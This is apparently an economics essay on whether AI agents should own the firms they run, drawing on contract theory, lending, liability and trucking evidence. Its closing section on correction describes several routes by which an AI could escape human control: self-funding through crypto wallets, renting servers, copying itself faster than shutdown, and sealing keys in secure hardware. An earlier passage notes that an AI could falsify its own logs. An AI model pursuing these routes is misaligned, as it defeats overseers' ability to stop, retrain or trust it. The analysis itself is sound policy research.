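The manoeuvre leaves the human worse off. An AI that expects to keep 50 from a success will pay at most 10 for the project. The human collects that 10 and, on average, another 20 later, for a total of 30, compared with 40 from a clean sale. The seller would therefore want to promise to leave the account open, if that promise could be made credible.

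| | Effort | Fee | Human's later share | AI's net gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sale | 0.80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Hold-up that the AI foresees | 0.40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| The same, but the AI has a fallback worth 60 | 0.64 | 25.6 | 12.8 | 0 | 38.4 |
| Hold-up that the AI does not foresee | 0.80 | 40 | 40 | −40 | 40 |

(All the sums are averages over success and failure.)

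The loss from hold-up depends on how badly the AI needs the asset. In the third row, the AI could earn 60 by delivering the work another way, so the two sides bargain only over the remaining 40. The AI then keeps 80 of the 100, and the loss shrinks from 10 to 1.6. The last row shows why premise 4 is needed. An AI that doesn't foresee the demand works at the efficient level and loses 40 to the other side, but no value is wasted. This can happen once, or many times if the AI doesn't remember the previous occasion.

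The AI reduces its effort only when the bargaining comes after the work. If the human had demanded payment for the account before the AI started, the two would have bargained over the expected surplus of 40. The AI would have paid 20 for access and then worked at 0.8. Foreseeing this, it would have offered 20 less for the project.

### Whether the sale transfers any control

None of this follows from the theorem about selling the firm. In that model effort is hidden, but the contract is complete because it fixes a payment for every outcome the parties can observe. Hart says explicitly that ownership is irrelevant when contracts are complete, even with moral hazard. Hidden effort only adds incentive constraints to the contract.

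The "sale" in the theorem can therefore be just a payment formula. A human could keep the title, the keys and the bank account, pay the AI the project's earnings minus 40, and collect any shortfall from the AI if the project fails. This arrangement would satisfy the theorem exactly. Anyone who argues that an AI should run a business because residual claimants have the best incentives is adding a claim about control that isn't in the theorem.

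The objection is correct about the theorem, but such a payment formula may not work outside the model. Grossman and Hart consider almost the same scheme, in which firm A buys firm B, keeps B's old owner on as manager, trades with B at the old prices, and pays the manager all of B's profit. If that worked, buying a supplier could never do harm, because the buyer could always reproduce the earlier arrangement and intervene only where it helped. Grossman and Hart argue that A's owner cannot commit to intervening selectively. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody specified in advance, so nobody can write an enforceable promise about when to use them.

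An AI that has a payment formula but no power to decide faces the same difficulty. The human might raise the price the project pays for computing, move its best customers to another product, or replace the AI just before a large payment falls due. A contract can forbid only the moves somebody has thought of, so the AI has to discount its stake to allow for the others.

A defender of complete contracts could also reply that the contract can set the rules for bargaining. Hart describes a clause under which one side makes a final offer and the other can only accept or refuse. If the AI held that right in the running example, it could offer the human a token sum for opening the account, keep nearly all of the 100, and work at close to 0.8. Neither side would need to transfer an asset. The clause works because only the AI's effort matters in this example. If the human's effort mattered too, the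 clause would leave the human with no reason to make any.

The other reply comes from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who showed that a well-designed contract can make the parties reveal what a court cannot see. In Hart's account, the mine manager states her cost of supplying clean coal. If she claims 60 when the true cost is 40, the power plant can challenge her and say 40. She then pays a large fine to a third party and chooses whether to supply at 50. If her cost really is 40, she will supply, which exposes the lie, and the plant receives the fine. If it is 60, she will refuse, and the plant pays a fine instead of receiving one. Knowing this, she tells the truth from the start, and the contract can reward her for low costs without giving her ownership of the mine.

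Hart knows of no real contract of this kind. He concludes that people are not rational enough to use them, and has changed his theory accordingly. Other economists have found that such contracts can fail when each party is even slightly unsure what the other knows. If people's limited rationality is the only obstacle, AI negotiators might be able to use these contracts, and the argument for giving an AI control would weaken as the negotiators improved.

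Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect contracts to stay incomplete even among machines, partly because the machines create more contingencies to cover. They infer that AI agents may need residual control to act when something unforeseen happens. An early experiment also gives some reason to doubt that clever contract design can solve the problem. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a renegotiable option, a contractual device that had raised investment among human subjects, did not protect investment when two language-model agents played the game. The agents played only once, with stated payoffs, so neither had a reputation to lose. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly might behave better.

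### Ownership without a gap in the contract

Foss and Foss (1999), in *Understanding Ownership*, answer the complete-contract objection by arguing that ownership can matter even when the contract covers everything, because terms can be expensive to enforce. A rental agreement can specify how to treat a car, but the renter can still drive it hard if the damage is difficult to detect afterwards. The rental company charges every customer for the expected wear, so a careful driver may do better to buy a car. Foss and Foss call the renter's power to drive the car hard an "appropriable control right", a power that the contract withholds but that its holder can exercise anyway because checking costs too much.

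Foss and Foss also see no good reason for an asymmetry in Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, which assumes that courts enforce ownership perfectly but cannot enforce many contract terms at all. They prefer an older tradition that separates legal title from economic rights, meaning what a person is actually able to do with a thing. A thief, for example, has economic rights over a stolen car. On this view, an AI that holds a firm's passwords and makes thousands of decisions a day may already have a good deal of control that nobody granted it, so a human's legal title to the business would not prove that the human controls it.

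The rental car example supports giving an agent the residual claim more than it supports giving it control. A driver who bears the fall in the car's value will look after it, even if someone else chooses the destinations. Foss and Foss argue persuasively that ownership is more than residual control, but their example shows little about who should make decisions the contract doesn't cover.

### Who should hold the unlisted decisions

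Incomplete contracts alone don't imply that the AI should have control. In the running example only the AI does any work, so the example was bound to favour giving it control. Hart and Moore give an example with more people. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that one tycoon values at 240 and nobody else wants. The meals have to be served on a particular yacht. If the yacht's skipper owns it, the chef must afterwards split the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. His third is 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he doesn't learn. If the chef or the tycoon owns the yacht, they can hire another skipper and split the 240 between the two of them. The chef then gets 120, so he learns.

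Now suppose the skipper can also spend 100 to learn the history of the islands, which is worth another 240 to the tycoon. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper now faces a three-way split and won't invest. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the skipper each bargain with the tycoon alone, each get 120, and both invest. The tycoon is the best owner, despite investing nothing, because both the others need the tycoon. If two AI agents replace the chef and the skipper, and a human client replaces the tycoon, the same reasoning favours human ownership of whatever the agents share.

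Indispensability also cuts against the AI in a more direct way. Hart points out that buying the mine would achieve little if nobody could replace its manager, because she could hold up the new owner by threatening to leave. An operator can usually replace one copy of a model with another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a related argument about knowledge, using a headquarters and two local managers. When the managers' knowledge of local conditions can't be transferred, the joint surplus is higher if they own the physical assets that go with it. Once AI turns that knowledge into data, headquarters can own both, and a sufficient condition for this to be better is

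λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's investment, and α is the fraction of that return the manager could obtain alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are writing mainly about human managers, but an AI agent's memory is data to begin with. A human owner who can copy it loses little local knowledge by keeping the assets. (They allow exceptions where communication is slow. A lander on Mars has to decide some things for itself.)

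*Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach* (Schmitz, 2019) shows that ownership can weaken the incentives of the party who has it. In the model, a researcher with no money invests in basic research, which raises the potential revenue from a later product. The researcher and a company then negotiate a contract, after which the researcher puts further effort into developing the product. In the standard theory, everyone can observe this later effort, and if only the researcher invests, giving ownership to the company can never increase the investment.

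In Schmitz's model, the company can't observe the researcher's later effort on development. It can't fine a researcher who has no money, so it has to motivate that effort with a bonus, which leaves the researcher with a rent. The rent is larger when the research has gone well, which encourages the researcher to invest. A researcher who owns the assets has a good fallback instead, and the company only has to match it. If the fallback is the same whether or not the research went well, it gives the researcher no reason to invest.

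Suppose, for instance, that potential revenue is 0.8 after good research and 0.4 after poor research, that the researcher could earn 0.4 without the company in both cases, and that each side has an even chance of making the final offer. Schmitz's formulas then give an investment of 0.15 when the company owns the assets and 0.12 when the researcher does, against a first-best of 0.24. With observable effort, both would be 0.12. The result reverses if the researcher's revenue without the company responds strongly enough to the investment, so Schmitz does not rule out ownership by the party that invests. But an AI with no money, whose work is worth little outside one company, fits his case well, and in that case the AI has a stronger reason to invest when humans own the assets than when it owns them itself.

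### Evidence from salespeople and truck drivers

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why ownership and strong incentives tend to go together, without assuming incomplete contracts. In its model, an agent divides its attention between producing output, which the principal can measure at least roughly, and looking after an asset whose value nobody can measure in time to reward the agent for it. The agent will do some work for a flat wage and divide its time as the principal asks. But if the principal owns the asset and pays even a small bonus for output, the agent neglects the asset entirely, so the best contract for an employee is a fixed wage.

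An agent that owns the asset may instead protect it too much and produce too little, so the best contract adds strong rewards for output. The paper cites studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent agents elsewhere. Most of the variables that hold-up theories emphasise, such as specific training, did not help predict the choice. Fast-food chains show a similar contrast, as franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive pay.

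In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, owning the asset means receiving the change in its value. They don't model the right to decide separately, so their evidence connects one kind of claim with another rather than with control. The trucking industry provides a closer test of whether claims and control go together.

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, compare American drivers who own their trucks with drivers who work for a company. An owner-driver bears the wear on his truck and makes the final decision on where it goes, which the industry calls "no forced dispatch". If he quits far from base, he can drive his truck away, while a company driver has to find his own way home. Baker and Hubbard accept that, in principle, one party could bear the wear while another directs the truck, but a company that directed a driver's truck without bearing the wear would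 send it on the hauls that ruin engines. They report that owner-drivers in the industry don't give up the right to refuse return loads. Some leases appear to remove this right, but the companies don't enforce those terms.

So ownership makes drivers more careful but harder to direct. A dispatcher may have to haggle with an owner over a profitable return load, or may not bother looking for one. If so, drivers should own their trucks more often when hauls are long, because careless driving is then harder to notice, and when return loads are scarce. Both patterns appear in the data. In 1987, owners drove 21.1 per cent of the trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, against 14.6 per cent of all trucks. They drove 18.1 per cent of trucks with trailers that seldom carry a return load, such as those for logs or livestock, and 14.0 per cent of the rest.

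Over the next five years, companies began installing on-board computers that recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell to 10.1 per cent. Baker and Hubbard grouped trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance, and found that driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the computers fastest. They attribute between a quarter and a half of the decline to the computers. Long-haul trucks with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without when a company driver drove, but only 0.13 more when the owner drove, which suggests that the recorders improved driving mainly where ownership had not already done so.

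The study is good evidence, but it has some weaknesses. Companies chose where to install the computers, and Baker and Hubbard can only partly correct for this. Their main estimates come from 426 of 3,676 groups. A simpler method applied to all the groups shows no clear effect, which they attribute to the many groups that had no owner-drivers to begin with. The estimate for short hauls has the wrong sign, which they attribute to the grouping. The difference in fuel economy is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

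### What activity logs imply for an AI

An AI agent usually leaves a far more detailed record than a truck. Its operator can log every command it issues, every file it opens and every token it uses. A reliable log would reveal the choices that *Contracting for LLM Delegation* treats as hidden. If effort in the running example consists of computing, a human who reads the log can order an effort of 0.8, pay the bill of 40 and keep the expected output of 80. The surplus is 40, as in a sale, and the AI needs neither a claim to the profits nor control.

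The trucking study suggests that ownership adds little once monitoring is good, a converse to Harris and Raviv's result on monitoring. On-board computers removed the main advantage of owner-drivers but did not change their haggling over return loads. By the same reasoning, an AI whose actions are well logged should resemble a company driver, who does not own the truck.

But a log is useful only to someone who can tell good work from bad. Dispatchers knew what good driving was and could easily recognise a steady speed on a chart. A research agent's log may show every experiment it ran without showing the reader whether a better one was available. The record also has to be accurate. Drivers handed their data to the dispatcher when they returned to base, sometimes on a floppy disk. An AI that can write to its own logs could falsify them, as a driver could if he were able to edit the disk.

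Whether bad measurement favours ownership by the agent, however, depends on what is hard to measure. It favoured ownership by truck drivers because the company could easily see whether a load had arrived but couldn't see how the driver had treated the engine. In the electronics firms, the sales themselves were hard to measure, and the companies preferred employees. An AI is therefore a plausible owner only where its output is easy to measure and its care of the underlying asset is not. Software maintenance may be such a case, since a client can count the features an AI delivers each month but may not discover for years what it has done to the code.

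## What an AI would need to own to buy the firm

An AI that would make a good owner must still be able to pay for the firm. In the running example, success brings in 100, failure brings in nothing, and the AI owes a fee of 40 either way. Even at the efficient effort of 0.8, the project fails one time in five. The argument for selling the firm assumes that the AI can then pay the 40 with money from outside the project.

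### What a penniless agent costs to motivate

The cap that limited liability puts on an agent's losses may come from the law or from the agent's lack of money. *Limited Liability Contracts* mentions bankruptcy clauses and the rule that shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Sappington's agent signs a contract, then learns whether conditions are good or bad, and may quit before doing any work. In a numerical example, the efficient output is 2 in good conditions, at a cost to the agent of 1, and ½ in bad conditions, at a cost of ¼. The surplus is therefore 1 in good conditions and ¼ in bad. If the two are equally likely, the average surplus is ⅝, which is the fee a seller would charge. An agent who is free to leave would quit in bad conditions rather than pay ⅝ for a surplus of ¼.

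The principal therefore keeps the business and pays for output. It could pay for the efficient output in both conditions, but it earns more by asking for 2⁄7 instead of ½ when conditions are bad. In good conditions, the agent can produce the smaller amount cheaply and blame bad luck, so the principal has to pay it extra to prevent this. Asking for less in bad conditions makes the pretence less profitable, which reduces the extra payment. The principal's average profit rises from about 0.53 to 0.57, but some worthwhile work goes undone.

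Something similar happens in the running example. A penniless AI can receive a bonus for success but can't pay a penalty for failure. With a bonus *b* it works at *b*/125, and the principal keeps 100 − *b* from each success, which on average comes to

*b*(100 − *b*)/125.

This is largest when *b* is 50, which gives the same outcome as the half share in the original example. The AI works at 0.4, which costs it 10, and earns a rent of 10, while the principal gets 20.

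The principal could get an effort of 0.8 by offering the full 100, but then it would have nothing left. *Microeconomics 2* (2012), a set of lecture notes, shows that in general the principal must pay the cost of the effort it induces plus a rent that rises with that effort, so it settles for less than the efficient level. In the running example the rent happens to equal the cost of effort, so the principal pays twice what each unit of effort costs the agent.

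An AI with its own money can pay something in advance. Laffont and Martimort show that, for an agent with two possible effort levels, each unit of money the agent can forfeit reduces its rent by one unit, until the rent reaches zero.

| AI's own wealth | Paid in advance | Bonus for success | Effort | Principal gets | AI's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.4 | 30 | 0 |
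| 22.5 | 22.5 | 75 | 0.6 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 100 | 0.8 | 40 | 0 |

The first 10 does nothing for incentives. The AI hands it over for a contract worth 10 and works exactly as before. Beyond that point the principal can collect more in advance only by offering a bigger bonus in return, so effort rises with wealth until, at 40, the contract is the textbook sale. (The table supposes that effort costs the AI something other than money. An AI that buys its own computing needs another 40 to work at 0.8, so it would have to start with 80.)

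Monitoring can also be worthwhile when the agent has no money. Harris and Raviv proved that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's effort adds nothing, but they assumed the agent can always pay. Suppose an AI with no money can choose only between high effort, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and costs it 40, and low effort, which succeeds with probability 0.4 and costs it 10. To get high effort with a bonus for success, the principal must offer 75. The bonus costs 60 on average and leaves the principal 20, so the principal does better to pay a flat 10 for low effort and keep 30.

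Suppose the principal can also make a crude inspection of the AI's activity log, which hard work passes 80 per cent of the time and slack work 60 per cent. The principal pays 75 only if the project succeeds and the log passes. The AI still works hard, but the principal pays only 48 on average, keeps 32, and now prefers hard work. *Microeconomics 2* shows more generally that any signal informative about effort reduces the rent.

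### Borrowing the fee

An AI that lacks the 40 might borrow it. Suppose the lender only needs to break even on average, and the AI promises to repay *D* after a success. After a failure the AI has nothing, so the lender gets nothing. The AI keeps 100 − *D* from each success and works at (100 − *D*)/125, so the lender can expect *D*(100 − *D*)/125. This is the same formula as the principal's profit above, so the most the AI can raise is 20, half of what it needs, by promising 50. Promising 60 would raise only 19.2, because the AI would keep less of each success and so work less.

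An AI with 20 of its own could borrow the rest of the fee, but it would lose 10, because its half of each success would be worth only 10 after the cost of effort. The seller therefore has to lower the price. At a price of 30, an AI with 10 can borrow 20 and break even. At 37.5, an AI with 22.5 can borrow 15 and work at an effort of 0.6. The effort levels match those in the table because effort depends on how much of each success the AI has promised away, whether to a seller or to a bank.

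With only two outcomes, a loan repaid with 50 and a half share of the output are the same contract. In 1990 the economist Robert Innes studied the case where output can take many values. He found that debt is the best contract if the agent is risk neutral and has limited liability, and the investor's payment is not allowed to fall as output rises. Debt leaves the agent everything above the repayment, so it rewards high output, which is more likely when the agent works hard. Laffont and Martimort show that without the restriction on the investor's payment, the best contract may pay the agent only for the one outcome that points most strongly to effort.

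These results concern an agent that chooses how hard to work. An agent that also chooses how much risk to take will use a loan differently. Suppose the AI has done the work and can finish the project in two ways. The safe way brings in 100 with probability 0.8, for an average of 80, and the risky way brings in 180 with probability 0.4, for an average of 72.

| What the AI holds | Average gain, safe way | Average gain, risky way | Choice |
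|---|---|---|---|
| All the output | 80 | 72 | Safe |
| Half the output | 40 | 36 | Safe |
| All the output, less a debt of 50 | 40 | 52 | Risky |
| A bonus of 50 for any success | 40 | 20 | Safe |

The indebted AI gains 12 by gambling, while the lender's expected repayment falls from 40 to 20. Economists call this risk-shifting. The borrower keeps whatever the project earns above the repayment, and the lender bears the losses when it earns less. A lender that expects this will offer less or insist on a say in how the AI finishes the project. The bonus looked identical to the loan when there was only one kind of success, but here it is much safer because the principal, not the AI, has the claim on the extra 80.

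### Whether a successful borrower ends up with everything

An AI that starts with little money might still earn enough to become an owner. In the running example, one success earns it the bonus of 50, which gives it enough to buy the next such project outright. It could also use the money in other ways, which matters for human control. A long-term lender can do better than paying a separate bonus for each project, because it can reward success with a larger share of future profits.

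Clementi and Hopenhayn (2006), in *A Theory of Financing Constraints and Firm Dynamics*, study an entrepreneur who needs a lender both to start a project and to supply working capital in every period. The project succeeds with a fixed probability *p* each period. Only the entrepreneur sees the revenue, so he can report a failure and pocket the money. The lender's remedy is to make the entrepreneur's claim on future income, called equity, depend on what he reports. He will hand over a payment τ after a success only if

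τ ≤ δ(*V*ᴴ − *V*ᴸ),

where *V*ᴴ and *V*ᴸ are the values of his equity after a reported success and a reported failure, and δ is the weight he puts on the next period.

Under the best contract, the lender takes all the revenue at first and supplies less working capital than would be efficient. Each success raises the entrepreneur's equity and each failure lowers it. A long enough run of failures can lead the lender to liquidate the firm. A run of successes can instead bring equity to

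*pR*(*k*\*)/(1 − δ),

where *k*\* is the efficient amount of working capital and *R*(*k*\*) the revenue from a success with that amount. From then on the lender supplies *k*\* in every period and the entrepreneur need never repay anything. Every firm eventually arrives at one of these two ends.

A borrower that survives obtains the full residual claim, but it must do more than pay off its debts. With the values Clementi and Hopenhayn use in their simulations, the formulas give a value of about 10.3 for the whole firm and about 17.1 for the threshold, so at the threshold the lender's claim is worth about minus 6.8. The entrepreneur has in effect saved 6.8 with the lender, and the interest pays for all future working capital. He is now rich enough to finance himself, much as the AI in the running example works at 0.8 only once it has the whole 40.

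The result also depends on patience and trust. Both sides in the model discount the future equally, so the entrepreneur loses nothing by waiting for his income. A copy of an AI that doesn't care what happens after its task has a discount factor δ of zero, so it would never hand over any payment, and no lender would fund it. Both sides must also keep to the contract for ever, even once the lender is supplying capital for nothing. An AI whose property rights are uncertain has good reason to doubt that the contract will be kept.

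Repeated success does not lead to full ownership in every reasonable model of lending. In a related 2007 model, Peter DeMarzo and Michael Fishman implement the best contract with equity, long-term debt and a line of credit. Once the borrower has repaid the credit line, it can start to receive dividends, but outside investors still hold the long-term debt.

The path to ownership is slow because the lender can't see the firm's revenue. Clementi and Hopenhayn note that if the lender could see it, the lender would supply the efficient amount of capital from the start, and the two sides could divide the surplus however they liked. An AI shop whose human backers can read the bank statements is closer to that case.

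### Damages the AI cannot pay

Besides the fee and the work, the AI may need money to compensate people it harms who never agreed to deal with it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cannot fully pay the damages for which a court finds them liable. These "judgment proof" parties take too little care because they do not pay for all the harm they cause.

Suppose the project has a 10 per cent chance of injuring outsiders, who would suffer a loss of 200. A precaution that costs 8 cuts the chance to 2 per cent. This reduces the expected loss by 16, so the precaution is worth taking. But an AI with assets of 40 can lose only 40, so the precaution saves it only 3.2 on average. It will pay for the precaution only if it has at least 100 to lose, and it can compensate the victims in full only if it has at least 200.

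Buying the firm makes this worse. An AI that starts with 40 and spends it all on the fee solves the effort problem, but it has nothing left to compensate anyone it injures before the project pays off. To pay the fee and also cover the possible damage, the AI would need 240 to buy a project with an expected surplus of 40.

A regulator could demand capital or insurance before letting an AI operate. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve people's decisions about whether to take part in a risky activity and how much care to take, but can also keep out parties with few assets whose activity would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance helps when the insurer can observe how careful the policyholder is. When it can't, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer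 pays for the accident. An insurer that can inspect an AI's logs and test the model may be better placed than most to observe care, provided the model it tests is the one that later does the work.

Owning capital also won't give an AI enough reason to take care if victims can't identify it as the injurer. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who can't pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom the victim can't catch. In the example, an AI with 200 in capital will still skip the precaution if victims trace fewer than half of the injuries to it.

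*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, a 2026 essay by soniafpearson, considers whether assets could restrain AI agents that no human or company answers for. It sets three conditions: the agent must persist over time, it must value money, and a legal system must be able to seize what it owns. Persistence is the hardest condition to meet, because whatever made the decision may no longer exist when the penalty arrives. A cryptographic key could tie the agent's actions to a registered legal entity, but the agent could leak the key, abandon the entity, or act through several entities at once. It could also shed its accident record this way, leaving insurers unable to price the risk.

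None of this matters for compensating victims, as long as the money is there. soniafpearson points to maritime law, under which a court could seize and sell a ship to pay a creditor even when the ship's owner was bankrupt or unknown. By the same reasoning, a bond that an AI deposits with a court could compensate victims even if the AI is indifferent to losing it. But such a bond would not make that AI any more careful, which is the other purpose of a stake.

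### Cheap entities and shared defects

An owner can also keep assets out of victims' reach by dividing them among separate entities. Having to pay for and manage fifty companies deters a human entrepreneur somewhat. Claudio Zucca's paper, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), starts from the observation that creating AI entities costs almost nothing.

Suppose an owner runs ten projects with 400 of capital in total, and one project causes a loss of 200. If one company holds all the projects, the victims collect 200. If each project sits in its own entity with 40 of capital, they collect only 40, and if the projects are grouped in pairs, they collect 80. A rule requiring 40 of capital per entity does little to compensate victims, even when every entity obeys it. Zucca would have the law add up liability across all entities under common control, so the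 victims in this example would collect the full 200.

That remedy fails when all ten projects run on the same defective model. If each causes a loss of 200 at the same time, the victims are owed 2,000 but can collect only 400, whether the owner has one company or ten. Insurers normally rely on accidents happening separately, so that premiums from policyholders who have no accident cover the losses of those who do. This pooling doesn't work when a shared defect causes the accidents together. The developer that trained the model is best able to prevent such a defect.

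Zucca compares the result to securitisation, in which a bank makes loans and sells them on to investors. The developer is like the bank, and the victims are like investors who hold the senior claims, which lose money only after the thinner layer of capital beneath them has gone. Unlike those investors, the victims don't choose the risk and aren't paid to bear it. In Zucca's analysis, efficient care would require the developer to keep nearly all of the loss that the deployers can't pay. Securitisation rules make the bank keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, though for somewhat different reasons.

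Capital rules can miss the problem too. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5 per cent standard, under which a company must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. A group of AI companies might have ordinary losses that never exceed 100 but share a defect with a 0.4 per cent chance each year of causing harm of 10,000. They would meet the standard with capital of 100, because their chance of ruin is below the 0.5 per cent it allows. A fix that halves the chance would prevent an average of 20 in harm a year, but it would be worth only 0.2 to the companies, because they can lose no more than their 100. A developer that bears 5 per cent of the harm would gain 1, so neither would pay for the fix if it costs 10.

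Bearing half the loss would give the developer just enough reason to make this particular fix. But a developer chooses among many fixes, and will make all the worthwhile ones only if it bears the whole loss. Zucca also recommends this for developers whose safety work nobody can observe. It is the argument for selling the firm, applied to damage instead of profit. Because the developer makes the hidden effort that prevents defects, making the AI a residual claimant would give the stake to the wrong party.

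The proposal's weak point is that developers also have limited assets. Zucca would therefore make them hold capital against the harm their models cause. But if a shared failure were large enough, no private company could hold enough capital to cover it, and the victims or the state would bear the remaining loss.

### Who bears the loss after a sale

The AI bought the project for 30, using 10 of its own money and a loan of 20. If the project fails and also injures outsiders, who lose 200, the total loss is 230. The AI bears 10, the lender 20 and the victims 200. If the law makes the developer pay the victims, the developer bears the 200 instead. Either way, the AI bears about 4 per cent of the loss, even though as the owner it made every decision that the contracts left open.

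Limited liability also lets human shareholders leave losses to creditors and victims, so it is not by itself a reason to treat AI owners differently. But the people in a human company stand to lose salaries and savings if it fails, and courts can sometimes reach past the company to punish them. As soniafpearson observes, a court that looked behind the legal identity of an AI with no human attached might find nothing to punish.

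Lenders are in a better position than victims because they can refuse to lend. They can also demand the right to approve large purchases or to take over after a missed payment, as banks commonly do with weak borrowers. A developer that must pay for every accident will want similar powers, including the power to retrain the model. Giving lenders and developers these powers removes the control that made the AI's claim to the profits valuable. Without them, the sale gives the AI control but leaves most of the risk with people who can't tell it what to do.

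## How ownership makes an AI harder to correct

A lender or developer that bears most of an AI owner's losses will want the power to stop or retrain the AI. That power is part of human correction, which is people's practical ability to stop, retrain, replace or overrule an AI system. Correction is usually simple today because the operator rents the computers, pays the bills and holds the passwords. An AI with its own income could take over these tasks one at a time, though each step depends on other facts about the AI.

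### From income to independence

An owner can save only what remains after it has paid its costs. In the running example, an AI that pays 40 for the project and another 40 for computing breaks even on average, so a seller who charges the full price leaves it nothing to save. If the seller accepts 30, the AI saves 10 per project. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, treat an agent as self-funding when

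E[*R*] ≥ *C*,

where *R* is its revenue over some period and *C* adds up model calls, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. This may not take much money. They cite one model with a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week without a break, and a different agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. A steady income is harder to earn. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from freelance projects, a leading agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, although agents have improved a great deal since.

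Savings help only if somebody will sell the AI what it needs. An AI has trouble opening a bank account, but it can use a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires a secret key but no proof of identity. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) names a service that sells the use of AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. But Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent still runs on a particular host's machines, and whoever shuts those down disables it, however much money it has. To escape this, the agent has to start new copies faster than people shut down the old ones. It also needs a model it can run elsewhere. If only the developer can run its model, the agent could move its memory and money but would have to continue with a different model.

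*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that models have copied themselves on a single machine but could not complete the whole process on outside servers, where identity checks were a particular obstacle. Models have probably come closer to completing it as they have improved, and legal ownership might help them further, since a registered company can pass checks that stop an anonymous program.

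Savings also affect the threat of dismissal, but only by changing what the AI can do afterwards. In the earlier repeated job, where hard work nets 8 per period and the first failure ends the job, an AI with nothing to do after dismissal works hard if δ, the weight it puts on the next period, is at least 0.75. If it could earn *w* per period elsewhere, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 15 / (20 − *w*).

If *w* is 2, δ must be at least 0.83 to keep the AI from slacking. If *w* is 5, δ would have to be 1, so even a very patient AI would slack, although the job still pays better than the alternative. Operators normally dismiss an AI by switching it off, which keeps *w* at zero. But an AI that can rent its own computers and find other clients loses only one customer when it is dismissed, so its *w* is above zero.

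The remaining step is protection against seizure, which could come from law or technology. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. If an AI held legal title to its account, its developer could not empty the account at will, but courts could also act against the AI as the owner.

An AI can control money with a secret key even without legal backing, but the key protects the money less than it seems to. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the payment systems under development for agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue two of these tokens, can freeze them and do so in response to sanctions requests. An AI could hold bitcoin instead, but its savings would rise and fall with bitcoin's price.

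### The right to stop and the ability to stop

Shareholders have the right to replace a company's board, yet the chief executive may dominate the board and in turn approve whatever the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Their explanation for the gap between the two is information. With probability *E* the principal learns enough to judge the available projects, and picks her own favourite. Otherwise she approves whatever the agent recommends, because their interests overlap somewhat and she might choose something worse by herself. If the agent is well informed with probability *e*, it has real authority over a share

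(1 − *E*)*e*

of decisions. A human who understands one decision in ten, working with an AI that understands nine in ten, leaves the AI in effective control of 81 per cent of them. Overwork and urgent deadlines push this share up by lowering *E*. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that propose the options and frame the trade-offs, which can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

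A sale makes the AI harder to correct even if the human keeps a legal veto, because a seller paid a fixed fee has no financial reason to find out when to use the veto.

Aghion and Tirole's principal can reverse a decision whenever she wants to, but people may not be able to reverse the decisions of an AI that holds its own keys. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) borrows the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to give a command and the probability that anyone obeys it. A right to stop an AI is therefore of little use to someone who can't tell when to stop it or has no working off switch.

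### AI agents that hold their own funds

Several AI agents already have wallets, and in most documented cases it is fairly clear who could override them. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by artist and researcher Andy Ayrey. *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* (Walker, 2025) reports that it made millions in cryptocurrency within a year. The money came largely from a token inspired by its posts on X. It had limited autonomy to post there, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a legal entity, so on his account Truth Terminal could not spend the money without a human.

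Automaton, a program from Conway Research, creates a wallet when first run and prompts the user for a name, a set of instructions and a "creator address". The program's creator reported buying more servers for these agents. Even if an automaton on those servers pays all its bills, it presumably stops if whoever controls the servers unplugs them.

Some developers have deliberately tried to give up control of an agent by running it inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's operator can't read. Nous Research used one to give an agent sole control of an email account, a Twitter account and a wallet, and says its staff never had access to the credentials. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls agents that seal their keys this way "sovereign". The method works only if the chip's maker hasn't kept a copy of the key (*Crypto x AI, AI x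 Crypto*). It also can't prevent the machine from losing power or Twitter from closing the account.

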